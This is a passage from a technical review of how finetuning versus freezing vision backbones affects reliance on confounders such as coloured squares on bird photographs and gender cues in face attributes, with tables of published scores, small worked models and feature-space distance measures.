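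Bontempelli and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on this dataset. A ProtoPNet compares regions of an image with learned prototypes of parts, such as a head or a wing. These networks used a pretrained VGG-11, a convolutional network, as their backbone. After 15 epochs (passes over the training images), the networks trained with squares and those trained without them both had nearly perfect F1 on the training images, but those trained with squares did clearly worse on the test images. Every prototype corresponds to a region of a real training image, so Bontempelli and colleagues could trace the worse results to prototypes that matched the squares.

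They also repaired the damage while still training the backbone, by supplying one example of each coloured square as a forbidden concept and penalising any prototype that responded to it. The corrected networks matched the test score of networks trained on clean images. An older method, which penalises prototypes for responding to irrelevant pixels, did not fully recover the score even with a mask of the relevant pixels for every training image. The successful correction suggests that the squares, rather than the small number of training photographs, caused most of the loss.

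### Frozen and finetuned features on the marked birds

Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2023), in *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms*, used the same marked bird images to compare frozen backbones with finetuned ones. They tested a ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and finetuned each for 15 epochs on the marked images. The journal version, *IDEAL* (2025), contains the same table of scores.

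The head was a prototype classifier in both conditions, with 15 prototypes. That is 10% of the training images, or about three per class. Angelov and colleagues chose them with k-means, a method that groups feature vectors into clusters. In one version the prototypes are the cluster centres, which are averages and correspond to no single photograph. In the other, the real training image nearest to each centre takes its place, so that a user can look at the prototypes. The F1 scores below are averages over five runs, in per cent:

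| Backbone | Prototypes | Frozen, clean | Frozen, squares | Drop | Finetuned, clean | Finetuned, squares | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Cluster centres | 90.67 | 80.70 | 9.97 | 92.85 | 66.58 | 26.27 |
| ViT | Nearest images | 88.57 | 82.88 | 5.69 | 92.80 | 73.99 | 18.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Cluster centres | 80.10 | 76.68 | 3.42 | 79.38 | 67.16 | 12.22 |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest images | 72.64 | 67.68 | 4.96 | 80.05 | 69.03 | 11.02 |
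| VGG-16 | Cluster centres | 80.01 | 78.52 | 1.49 | 81.98 | 73.19 | 8.79 |
| VGG-16 | Nearest images | 72.11 | 64.13 | 7.98 | 78.90 | 71.00 | 7.90 |

On clean data, the ViT with cluster centres scored about 2 points lower with frozen features than with finetuned ones. When the training images had squares, the frozen features scored 14 points higher. The squares lowered the frozen score by about 10 points and the finetuned score by about 26.

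The prototype head does not explain the finetuned ViT's drop in score, because the network also dropped by about 25 points with the head trained during finetuning, from 93.92 on clean data to 69.06 on data with squares. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with their own heads dropped by about 13 and 10 points. Of the three networks, the finetuned ViT scored highest on clean data and lowest on data with squares, although the intervals around the scores with squares overlap.

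VGG-16 reverses the order when the prototypes are real images, scoring 71.00 on the marked data with finetuned features and 64.13 with frozen ones. But the gap was almost as large without the squares, which lowered both scores by about 8 points. Finetuning made VGG-16 a better classifier here without changing its sensitivity to the marker. ResNet-50 with the same kind of prototypes also scored slightly lower on the marked data when frozen, but the squares lowered the frozen version's score by 5 points and the finetuned version's by 11. Scores on the marked data alone would not show this difference.

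Subtracting the frozen drop from the finetuned drop gives the extra loss that came with finetuning. Angelov and colleagues give a confidence interval for each score. Combining the four intervals behind each row, as if their errors were independent, gives these rough ranges:

| Backbone | Prototypes | Extra loss with finetuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Cluster centres | 16.3 ± 6.6 |
| ViT | Nearest images | 13.1 ± 6.0 |
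| ResNet-50 | Cluster centres | 8.8 ± 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest images | 6.1 ± 3.6 |
| VGG-16 | Cluster centres | 7.3 ± 2.8 |
| VGG-16 | Nearest images | −0.1 ± 4.5 |

Five of the six ranges lie above zero. Angelov and colleagues conclude that finetuning is consistently inferior when the data are confounded. This roughly holds for the loss caused by the squares, but the frozen features scored higher in only four of the six comparisons. They also wrote in the 2023 preprint that the gap decreases for big ViT models, but in their table the gap on marked data is widest for the ViT. The journal version omits this remark about big ViT models.

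### How much weight the bird experiment can bear

Bontempelli and colleagues report about 20 test images per class, or about 100 in total. At a score of 80%, the sampling error on 100 images is 4 points, and the ViT's lead of 14 points is roughly 14 photographs. Both versions were tested on the same photographs, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between separate samples. However, the five runs repeated the training on the same five species, and another set of birds or a less conspicuous marker could produce a different gap.

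The experiment also lacks a control for the side effects of the squares. The squares correlate with the label, but they also cover parts of some birds and make the training images look different from the test images. Drawing squares at the same rate on all five classes, with colours chosen at random, would keep these side effects and remove the correlation. Another control would be to put the wrong class's square on the test images and count how often the model predicts that class. Without such controls, some of the 26-point drop could come from the change in appearance. The correction by Bontempelli and colleagues makes this less likely, since their networks were trained on images with the same squares and still matched the clean baseline once the penalty was in place. However, their backbone was a VGG-11, and a ViT may respond differently.

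The ViT differs from the two convolutional networks in its pretraining as well as its architecture, so these results don't establish that vision transformers are more vulnerable. Its weights come from SWAG, a weakly supervised method that used 3.6 billion Instagram images, with ImageNet added. Its frozen features were also much better at classifying these birds on clean data, scoring 90.67 against about 80 for the convolutional networks. In the linear theory, good pretrained features are one of the conditions under which freezing helps, so the wide gap may reflect the pretraining more than the attention layers. Repeating the test with a self-supervised ViT such as DINOv2, and with a convolutional network pretrained on the same images as the SWAG model, would help to separate the effects of pretraining and architecture.

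The "clean" condition lacks the squares but may still contain other confounders. In a second experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for confounders that occur naturally in CUB. They trained ProtoPNets on whole photographs and on birds with the background removed, and tested both on images with shuffled backgrounds. In the five classes most affected, some prototypes matched branches or patches of sky. When a user rejected the branches for one class, the next round of training produced a prototype that matched a chain instead. After two rounds of correction, the average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Even in the experiment with squares, the corrected networks occasionally used the water as a cue. The finetuned ViT's small advantage on clean data may therefore come partly from backgrounds that the training and test photographs share.

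### Why the frozen features also lost accuracy

Freezing reduced the damage from the squares but did not prevent it. The geometry of the prototype head shows how a frozen backbone can still fail. Let $\delta$ be the shift that a square causes in an image's feature vector, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the typical feature vectors of a marked species and an unmarked one, both photographed without squares. The prototypes of the marked species come from images with squares, so they are off by $\delta$. A typical test bird of that species then lies at distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$ from its own prototype and at distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the prototype of the other species. The classifier gets it wrong when

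$$\lVert\delta\rVert > \lVert\Delta\rVert$$

Freezing the backbone keeps both lengths as they were after pretraining. If a coloured square barely changes the backbone's output, $\delta$ is short and most birds are still classified correctly. The errors should then occur among species that look alike, such as the black-footed and sooty albatrosses, for which $\Delta$ is also short. Finetuning can lengthen $\delta$, because the square predicts the label perfectly in the training data. Consistent with this, Angelov and colleagues found that marked training images were further from unmarked test images in the finetuned ViT than in the frozen one.

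Angelov and colleagues also show one prediction in detail, for a test photograph of a black-footed albatross, one of the marked species. In the frozen ViT, the nearest prototype was a black-footed albatross at distance 39.120 and the next was a sooty albatross at 39.138, so the prediction was barely correct. In the finetuned ViT, the three nearest prototypes were all sooty albatrosses, a species with no square in its training images. A single photograph proves little, but this is the kind of error one would expect from the inequality.

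### A linear probe might do worse

A linear probe trained on confounded CUB can learn to rely on the square because the square helps predict the class in the training data, whereas a prototype head cannot because it weights all directions equally.

An invented example with two frozen features illustrates the difference. Suppose a marked and an unmarked species lie 3 units apart along the first feature, the bird's shape, with a standard deviation of 1 within each species. The square shifts the marked images by 1 unit along the second feature, where the standard deviation is only 0.25 because every image of the marked species has the same square.

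- With one prototype per species, a typical test bird without a square lies 1 unit from its own prototype and 3 units from the other. The prediction is correct.
- A linear head fitted by least squares weights each direction by the separation between the species divided by the variance within them. The shape gets a weight of 3/1 = 3, and the square gets 1/0.0625 = 16. Measured from the midpoint between the two species, the test bird is at +1.5 in the direction of shape and at −0.5 in the direction of the square. Its score is 3 × 1.5 − 16 × 0.5 = −3.5, which means the wrong species.

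Both heads use the same backbone and training images. The linear head fails because it gives the square a large weight for being consistent, even though the shape separates the species by three times as much. A penalty on large weights brings the linear head closer to the prototype head. If the penalty in effect adds 1 to both variances, the weights fall to 1.5 and about 0.94, the score becomes roughly +1.8, and the prediction is correct again.

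Angelov and colleagues did not test a linear probe on the marked birds, so their 14-point lead applies to frozen features with a prototype head. It is uncertain whether the lead would hold with a trained linear head, because Mehta and colleagues' linear probe did poorly on Waterbirds after training on the skewed set.

Using the same head for both conditions is nevertheless a strength of the experiment. Only the features differ between the frozen and finetuned columns, so the extra loss must come from them. The experiment does not show whether finetuning erased information about the birds or only let the squares dominate it. Building the prototypes from unmarked photographs, with the finetuned backbone unchanged, would answer that. If the scores recovered, the bird features would still be there, as they were in Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50.

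### A gender cue from pretraining

The squares were absent from the ViT's pretraining data, or at least would not be expected to predict anything there. Freezing looks less attractive when the backbone already contains the confounder. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) created that situation by training a ResNet-50 from random weights to tell men from women in CelebA portraits, which produced a backbone with strong gender features. For comparison, they trained three other backbones to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces.

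They then finetuned every layer of each backbone to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes, using only 1,024 images. To measure reliance on gender, they compared false positive rates for men and women. If a model wrongly detects bags under the eyes more often on men than on women, gender is probably influencing its predictions. The model that started from the gender backbone had a larger gap between men and women than every comparison model for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven.

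Part of the explanation is how closely each attribute goes with gender in the finetuning data. Wang and Russakovsky define the correlation level as

$$\frac{N(\text{women with the attribute})}{N(\text{women with the attribute}) + N(\text{men with the attribute})}$$

so that, with equal numbers of men and women in the data, 50% means no correlation. They repeated the finetuning with each attribute set to 80% and analysed the resulting 22 cases with a regression. The finetuned model inherited more of the bias when the correlation was stronger, with a coefficient of 2.19 and a 95% interval from 0.53 to 3.85. It also inherited more when gender was easier to learn than the attribute itself, with a coefficient of 1.30 and an interval from 0.27 to 2.34. Both effects have the sign that simplicity bias would lead one to expect, but with only 11 attributes their size is uncertain.

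The effect of pretraining on bias also depended on the number of finetuning images. For earrings, a backbone pretrained on gender led to the same bias as one pretrained on another attribute once there were about 512 images. For eyebags, which are harder to see and more closely linked to gender, this took about 4,096. With the full set of about 130,000 images, even a network that started from random weights matched the pretrained ones in performance and bias, so any remaining bias must have come from the finetuning data.

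In the bird experiment, finetuning on about 150 photographs was enough to increase the influence of the squares, while in the eyebags task it took thousands of portraits to weaken the influence of gender. The backbones and tasks differ too much to compare these numbers directly. The contrast still fits the regression, because a coloured square is easy to see and predicts its class perfectly, and training on the eyebags label does little to make the network unlearn gender as long as the two remain correlated.

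### Changing the finetuning data

Wang and Russakovsky then asked whether a better choice of finetuning images could remove an inherited bias. They used several widely available backbones and finetuned each on versions of the data with different correlation levels, while the test set kept its original level. One of their examples is MoCo, a self-supervised backbone, on eyebags. Women make up 20% of the people with eyebags in the test data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a random face with eyebags a higher score than a random face without them, and the false positive rate for women minus that for men:

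| Women among training faces with eyebags | AUC, new images | Difference, new images | AUC, reweighted images | Difference, reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A difference of −0.46 means that, among people without eyebags, the model wrongly reported eyebags 46 percentage points more often for men than for women. Raising the share of women from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of that difference and left the AUC unchanged. At 40%, almost all of the difference was gone and the AUC had fallen by 0.03. Some of this drop would be expected even from a better model, because gender still predicts eyebags in the test set and a model that stops using it loses useful information.

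The "new images" columns require more photographs of the rarer combination, with the total kept at 1,024. If no more are available, giving more weight to the existing ones also works, though less well. Both remedies require knowing the confounder and having labels for it, so neither would help with a hospital marker that nobody has noticed.

On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the pattern was less regular. One task was to recognize chairs, which appeared more often with men in that experiment. With a backbone pretrained on photographs of places, raising the correlation level from 20% to 40% changed the difference in false positives from −0.024 to −0.002 and left the AUC at 0.84. The original difference was small, so this result is weaker support than the one on eyebags.

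A second set of experiments in the paper covers groups that are rare in the pretraining data. In one, an ImageNet backbone recognised 15 household objects in geographically diverse photographs with 8.4% accuracy, and a backbone pretrained on more diverse images reached 13.1%. When the share of diverse photographs in the 128 finetuning images rose from 10% to 20%, the ImageNet backbone reached 21.7%. The more diverse backbone was not finetuned on the same additional photographs in that comparison, so the result is weak evidence about which backbone is better. The result also reflects a lack of training images of certain objects, and explaining it doesn't require a confounder.

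All of these experiments used a ResNet-50 and updated every layer. Wang and Russakovsky describe their results as an upper bound on what finetuning can do. The results show that finetuning can overwrite an inherited cue when the new data discourage relying on it. Wang and Russakovsky did not test a frozen version of the same backbones, so the results don't show how much worse a linear probe would have done.

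### When freezing preserves the confounder

*When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, a 2022 study by Salman and colleagues, points to the risk of freezing layers. Its biases resemble backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a trigger pattern in the training data that later controls the model's predictions. According to Wang and Russakovsky, the bias from pretraining persisted in some of these experiments even when the new dataset did not contain it. They think freezing probably explains why this result differs from their own. That is plausible, but the two studies also planted different kinds of bias, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of freezing.

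A small calculation shows what finetuning can do that a frozen backbone cannot. Suppose pretraining has merged the bird and a marker into one feature, $z = x_c + x_s$, where both parts vary independently with variance 1 in the finetuning data. The correct output is $x_c$. A linear probe can only multiply $z$ by a number. Its best choice is ½, which gives

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_c + \tfrac{1}{2}x_s$$

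and leaves half of the variance in the labels unexplained. The probe relies on the marker as much as on the bird although the marker tells it nothing about the new labels. Finetuning can change the two parts of the feature separately, and since the marker only adds error, gradient descent shrinks its weight towards zero.

If the backbone has another feature that responds to the marker alone, a probe can use it to subtract the marker, and the disadvantage disappears. Real backbones have hundreds of features, so they are unlikely to merge two visible properties completely. A prototype head cannot make this subtraction, even when the features would allow it.

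The advantage therefore depends on both stages of training:

| Confounder in the pretrained features | Confounder in the finetuning images | What the choice of method changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Predicts the label | Freezing can keep its influence small, as with the squares and a prototype head |
| Strong | Predicts the label | Both methods have a reason to use it, and finetuning may strengthen it or favour the core feature |
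| Strong | Present, but unrelated to the label | Finetuning can remove it from the features, while a probe can only reduce its weight |
| Strong | Absent | A frozen backbone keeps its full response, and finetuning has no direct signal to remove it |

In the last case, which Wang and Russakovsky describe in the work of Salman and colleagues, none of the finetuning images contain the trigger. Roh and colleagues' second lemma implies that finetuning is not guaranteed to remove the confounder's influence here either. The confounder can still lose influence if later layers change, but only as a side effect of learning something else. The trigger also can't be detected from the training loss or the accuracy on held-out images from the same source, because it affects neither.

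## Measuring overfitting in the feature space

Feature vectors can reveal changes that training loss and accuracy miss. Angelov and colleagues use four measurements of the features to argue that finetuning overfits, and other researchers have proposed more. But feature-space overfitting can happen even when the training data contains no confounder, so each measurement might give the same result without one.

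### Transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

Features that have overfitted to one dataset should do worse on another. To test this, one finetunes a backbone on dataset A, freezes it and builds a classifier from its features on dataset B. Write $\phi_0$ for the pretrained backbone, $\phi_A$ for the finetuned one and $a_B$ for test accuracy on B. The loss from finetuning is then

$$a_B(\phi_0) - a_B(\phi_A)$$

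Angelov and colleagues finetuned their ViT-B/16 for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They then tested it on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in 100 classes. For the head, they used a prototype classifier and chose the prototypes at random, by k-means, or by xDNN, a procedure that picks images from dense regions of the feature space.

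| Prototypes | Frozen (%) | Finetuned on CIFAR-10 (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 72.39 | 63.86 | 8.53 |
| xDNN | 76.24 | 64.55 | 11.69 |
| k-means | 79.12 | 73.49 | 5.63 |

CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.4 to 0.5 points, and all three losses are much larger than that. However, the finetuned column comes from a single finetuned backbone, and another run could give somewhat different losses. On CIFAR-10, the finetuning task, accuracy with k-means prototypes rose from 95.59% to 98.53%, a gain of about 3 points, compared with a loss of more than 5 points on the related CIFAR-100.

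The loss can be explained without a confounder. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maple and oak trees, while CIFAR-10 has only animals and vehicles. Classifying those does not require distinguishing maples from oaks, so finetuning on CIFAR-10 may weaken that distinction. This specialisation would occur even if every CIFAR-10 label depended only on core features. The same backbone finetuned on CIFAR-100 reached 90.48% on that dataset with k-means prototypes, so the features are worse only when used for a task other than the one they were finetuned for.

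It is also unclear how much information the finetuned features lost. If finetuning shrank the direction that separates maples from oaks to a tenth of its former size, a prototype classifier would hardly use it, but a linear probe could scale it up again. Accuracy falls about half as much with k-means prototypes as with xDNN, which suggests the choice of head accounts for part of the effect. Angelov and colleagues report a linear-probe accuracy of 82.79% on CIFAR-100 for the frozen features, but none for the features finetuned on CIFAR-10, which would help to distinguish information that was lost from information that was only scaled down.

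### When any prototype will do

The second measurement compares prototypes chosen at random with prototypes chosen by k-means. With frozen features the choice matters a great deal. After finetuning, Angelov and colleagues find no significant difference, and they explain this by the clear separation of the classes: images of one class lie so close together that any of them can stand for the rest. Their full results, in per cent, support this for most backbones:

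| Backbone and dataset | Prototypes | Frozen, random | Frozen, k-means | Gap | Finetuned, random | Finetuned, k-means | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.23 | 95.59 | 2.36 | 98.56 | 98.53 | −0.03 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 72.39 | 79.12 | 6.73 | 89.90 | 90.48 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1,200 | 41.66 | 62.67 | 21.01 | 78.94 | 79.84 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 120 | 50.13 | 74.48 | 24.35 | 87.48 | 92.24 | 4.76 |
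| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1,200 | 26.16 | 51.99 | 25.83 | 53.83 | 73.83 | 20.00 |

VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 is a clear exception. Finetuning raised its accuracy by more than 20 points, yet k-means prototypes still beat random ones by 20 points. A backbone can therefore adapt to a task without forming a tight cluster for each class.

A simple model shows why tight clusters make the choice unimportant. Let two classes have centres a distance $\Delta$ apart in a space of $D$ dimensions, let the images of each class scatter around its centre with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and give each class one prototype. The classifier is right when a test image is closer to its own prototype than to the other. The average lead of the right prototype, measured in squared distance and divided by its standard deviation, is

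$$\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\ \text{ for class centres}, \qquad \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{8\Delta^2\sigma^2 + 12D\sigma^4}}\ \text{ for random images}$$

With $D = 768$, $\Delta = 6$ and $\sigma = 1$, the ratio is 3 for centres (about 0.1% errors) and 0.37 for random images (about 36% errors). A random image is far from its own class centre in hundreds of irrelevant directions, and this scatter outweighs the difference between the classes. If finetuning reduces $\sigma$ to 0.2, the ratios become 15 and 7, and both kinds of prototype almost always give the right class. In practice a class has many prototypes, and the gap between centres and random images is smaller.

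"Overfitting" is an odd name for this result. The accuracies in the table come from test images, so the clusters are also tight for new photographs from the same source, as one would hope after training. The gap between random and k-means prototypes also does not depend on which features the clusters formed around. In the marked bird data, a backbone could group all crested auklets by their shape or by their blue squares, and random prototypes would do well on marked images in both cases. The gap therefore measures specialisation, as the transfer test does, but not reliance on confounders.

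### t-SNE plots

t-SNE is a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors on a flat page so that neighbours stay neighbours. For feature vectors $z_i$ it first computes how likely image $i$ is to have image $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert z_i - z_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ for each pair, defines similar probabilities for the points on the page, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible.

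Angelov and colleagues' plots of CIFAR-10 show cleaner separation between classes after finetuning, for both the ViT and a ResNet-101. They also plotted the marked birds. With the finetuned ViT, clean test images of the marked species lay nearer to similar unmarked species than to the marked training images of their own species. With the frozen ViT, the training and test images of each species matched better.

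The t-SNE plots are consistent with the drop in F1 on the marked birds, but they can mislead about size and distance. t-SNE sets $\sigma_i$ separately for every image to give each one roughly the same effective number of neighbours. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore appear the same size, so the plots cannot confirm that classes contracted. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, and the layout changes with the random start and the neighbour setting. The plots can suggest what to measure, but they do not provide a number for comparing the frozen and finetuned backbones.

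### Distance between marked and clean birds

The fourth measurement does supply one. The Wasserstein-2 distance compares two clouds of points by the cheapest way to move one onto the other. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the feature vectors of one species' marked training images and $z'_1,\dots,z'_m$ those of clean test images. A transport plan $\pi$ states how much weight moves from each $z_i$ to each $z'_j$, where every training vector sends out a total of $1/n$ and every test vector receives $1/m$. Then

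$$W_2^2 = \min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, C_{ij}, \qquad C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z'_j\rVert^2$$

Finding the best plan exactly means solving a linear program, which, as *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) notes, can be too expensive for many applications. That paper credits Cuturi (2013) with an approximation that runs orders of magnitude faster. It adds a term that rewards plans for spreading the weight out:

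$$W_{2,\epsilon}^2 = \min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} + \epsilon \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\log(nm\,\pi_{ij})$$

The solution has the form $\pi_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\epsilon}\, v_j$. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with every $v_j$ at 1 and alternates between two updates until the numbers settle:

$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{1/n}{\sum_j e^{-C_{ij}/\epsilon}\,v_j}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \frac{1/m}{\sum_i e^{-C_{ij}/\epsilon}\,u_i}$$

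The first update makes every training vector send out the right amount, and the second makes every test vector receive the right amount.

Speed comes at the price of a bias, as *Feature-aligned N-BEATS with Sinkhorn divergence* (2023) points out. Suppose both clouds consist of the same two points, whose squared distance is 1. The true distance between the clouds is zero, because every point can stay where it is. With $\epsilon = 1$, the regularised plan still sends 27% of the weight to the wrong point, at a transport cost of 0.27. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting the cost of moving each cloud onto itself:

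$$S_\epsilon(P,Q) = W_{2,\epsilon}^2(P,Q) - \tfrac{1}{2}W_{2,\epsilon}^2(P,P) - \tfrac{1}{2}W_{2,\epsilon}^2(Q,Q)$$

Angelov and colleagues used a software library for this calculation and set its smoothing parameter to 0.00001. This value is so small compared with feature distances of tens of units that the extra term hardly affects the result.

Two heat maps show the distance from each species' training images to each species' test images. In the finetuned ViT, the clean test images of the black-footed albatross, a marked species, were closer to the training images of the sooty albatross, which had no squares, than to those of their own species. In the frozen ViT, the albatrosses were also close together, but each species' test images were still closest to its own training images.

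Of the four measurements, this one tests the claim about confounders most directly. It compares images of the same species with and without the confounder, using the same quantity as a prototype classifier. If the marked training images differ from the clean test images only by a shift $\delta$ of every feature vector, the Wasserstein-2 distance between them is $\lVert\delta\rVert$. If an unmarked species differs from the test images only by a shift $\Delta$, its distance from them is $\lVert\Delta\rVert$. Under these assumptions, the finetuned heat map shows that the earlier condition for an error, $\lVert\delta\rVert > \lVert\Delta\rVert$, holds.

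### Putting two feature spaces on one scale

Angelov and colleagues also say that the marked training data are farther from the clean test data in the finetuned space than in the frozen one. Unlike the comparison between two albatrosses in a single heat map, this one is between distances in two spaces, which need not use the same unit. Multiplying every feature vector by 10 multiplies every Wasserstein-2 distance by 10 but does not change a prototype classifier's predictions.

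Raw distances can be misleading. Suppose the marked birds lie 10 units from the clean birds of their species in the frozen space, and the nearest other species is 12 units away. In the finetuned space, these distances are 15 and 30. The raw distance between marked and clean birds has grown by half, but relative to the distance between species it has fallen from 0.83 to 0.50, so the finetuned classifier is safer.

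The 2023 preprint by Angelov and colleagues calls the features normalised. That cannot mean vectors of length 1, which are never more than 2 units apart, because the printed distances between birds are near 39. For the albatross photograph discussed earlier, distances to the prototypes ran from 39.120 to 39.925 in the frozen space and from 39.182 to 39.890 in the finetuned one. The two spaces probably had a similar overall scale, at least for that photograph, and the contrast between the heat maps is then more than a change of unit. Still, Angelov and colleagues describe no step that puts the two spaces on a common scale. One could divide by the average distance between species, or replace the squared distance with cosine distance, which *Wasserstein Contrastive Representation Distillation* (2020) calls a popular choice:

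$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{z_i^\top z'_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z'_j\rVert}$$

Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors, but it doesn't remove every difference between the spaces, since finetuning may also stretch some directions and shrink others.

The samples are also small. Bontempelli and colleagues list 150 original training photographs and 132 test images for the five species, or about 30 and 26 per species. In 768 dimensions, even two samples from the same cloud are far apart, because no two images agree in all the irrelevant directions. If every direction has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently, two random vectors lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 39.2$ units apart, and pairing the vectors optimally reduces this only slightly. A real shift of 10 units would then raise the distance from about 39.2 to only about 40.5. The printed distances near 39 are consistent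 with this estimate, although they come from one photograph and the match could be a coincidence. Subtracting the transport cost from a clean cloud to itself doesn't help, because with almost no smoothing that cost is practically zero.

The marked dataset allows a better baseline, because its squares are drawn onto ordinary photographs and the unmarked originals still exist. Let $T_k'$ be the marked training images of species $k$, $T_k$ the same photographs without squares, and $S_k$ the clean test images. The quantity

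$$\frac{W_2^2(T_k', S_k) - W_2^2(T_k, S_k)}{\text{average squared distance between species}}$$

cancels most of the distance that comes from sampling, and it has no unit. One could even skip the transport problem, run each photograph through the backbone with and without its square, and average the differences to get $\delta$ directly. Either calculation, done for both backbones, would put a number on the change that the heat maps show.

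Neither would establish why the feature vectors moved, because the distance also includes the side effects of the squares. The distance also describes a prototype classifier better than a linear one. The heat maps cover only the ViT and the final feature vector, and Angelov and colleagues list the lack of analysis of intermediate layers as a limitation of their study.

### Accuracy lost on other tasks

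Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, extend the transfer test to many datasets and replace the prototypes with a linear probe. They call the effect concept forgetting. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that played no part in the finetuning, they define

$$\Delta_{LP}(\mathcal{D}) = A_{LP}(\text{finetuned backbone}, \mathcal{D}) - A_{LP}(\text{pretrained backbone}, \mathcal{D})$$

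where $A_{LP}$ is the test accuracy of a linear probe trained on $\mathcal{D}$. A negative value means that the features have become less useful for that task. They prefer a probe to CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which compares an image's vector with the text vectors of the class names. Finetuning only the image encoder can move the images away from the text vectors while the classes remain perfectly separable, and a new probe can still separate them.

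A CLIP ViT-B/32 was finetuned on ten datasets in turn. The table gives the average change on the other datasets, in points, for ordinary finetuning and for LP-FT, which trains the head first. For ordinary finetuning, the head started from the text vectors of the class names.

| Finetuned on | Content | Ordinary finetuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects | −0.96 | −0.11 |
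| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | −1.26 | −0.87 |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | −1.56 | −0.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals, vehicles | −1.60 | −0.81 |
| DTD | Textures | −3.01 | −1.76 |
| RESISC45 | Aerial scenes | −3.79 | −2.27 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | −5.72 | −3.75 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | −5.90 | −0.94 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | −8.76 | −6.02 |
| SVHN | House numbers | −11.12 | −8.73 |

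Ordinary finetuning lowered the average in all ten cases, by 4.4 points overall. Finetuning on the two datasets of digits lowered it the most, and finetuning on the datasets of varied photographs lowered it the least. LP-FT lowered the average less in every row, by 2.6 points overall, which is consistent with the theory that a poor starting head causes part of the distortion.

The result holds for other backbones. Mukhoti and colleagues finetuned nine models on ImageNet and averaged the change over five other tasks. Larger models forgot less in every family. CLIP lost 2.92 points with ViT-B/16 and 2.33 with the larger ViT-L/14. DINOv2 lost 2.71 points in its base size and 1.92 in its large size. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches, lost 5.10 points in the smaller size and 4.26 in the larger. The masked autoencoders had seen about 1.3 million images in pretraining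 and DINOv2 142 million, so either the size of the pretraining set or the training method could explain the difference between the families.

The average depends heavily on the choice of test tasks. For the CLIP ViT-B/32 finetuned on ImageNet, accuracy falls by an average of 1.26 points over seven datasets, but by 3.02 over five of those. If both averages come from the same model, accuracy on the other two datasets, car models and handwritten digits, must have risen by about 3 points on average. Finetuning can make a backbone's features worse for one kind of image and better for another.

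Mukhoti and colleagues also tracked how far the features moved. For each image they joined the outputs of several layers into one long vector $\Phi$ and computed

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Phi_{\text{finetuned}}(x_i) - \Phi_{\text{pretrained}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Models that moved further tended to forget more. Penalising this movement during finetuning prevented most of the forgetting, but the penalty was much less effective when it covered only the last layer. A weakness of the distance $d$ is that rotating the whole feature space would make it large without removing any information.

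These ten datasets were not chosen for their confounders. A network finetuned on house numbers may lose information about fabric texture even if every training label depends only on the digit. Conversely, a backbone finetuned on birds marked with squares might respond strongly to the squares but lose nothing on satellite images, so $\Delta_{LP}$ would be zero even though the classifier failed. The definition is more useful for confounders if $\mathcal{D}$ consists of the same species without squares. A probe trained on those images would show whether the bird features survived finetuning. If the network scored badly with its original head but well with the new probe, it would have kept the core features but failed to use them.

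### Layer-by-layer similarity and effective rank

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of features are without requiring a common scale. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). One runs the same $n$ images through both backbones, collects the feature vectors as the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtracts the mean of each column. The linear version is

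$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

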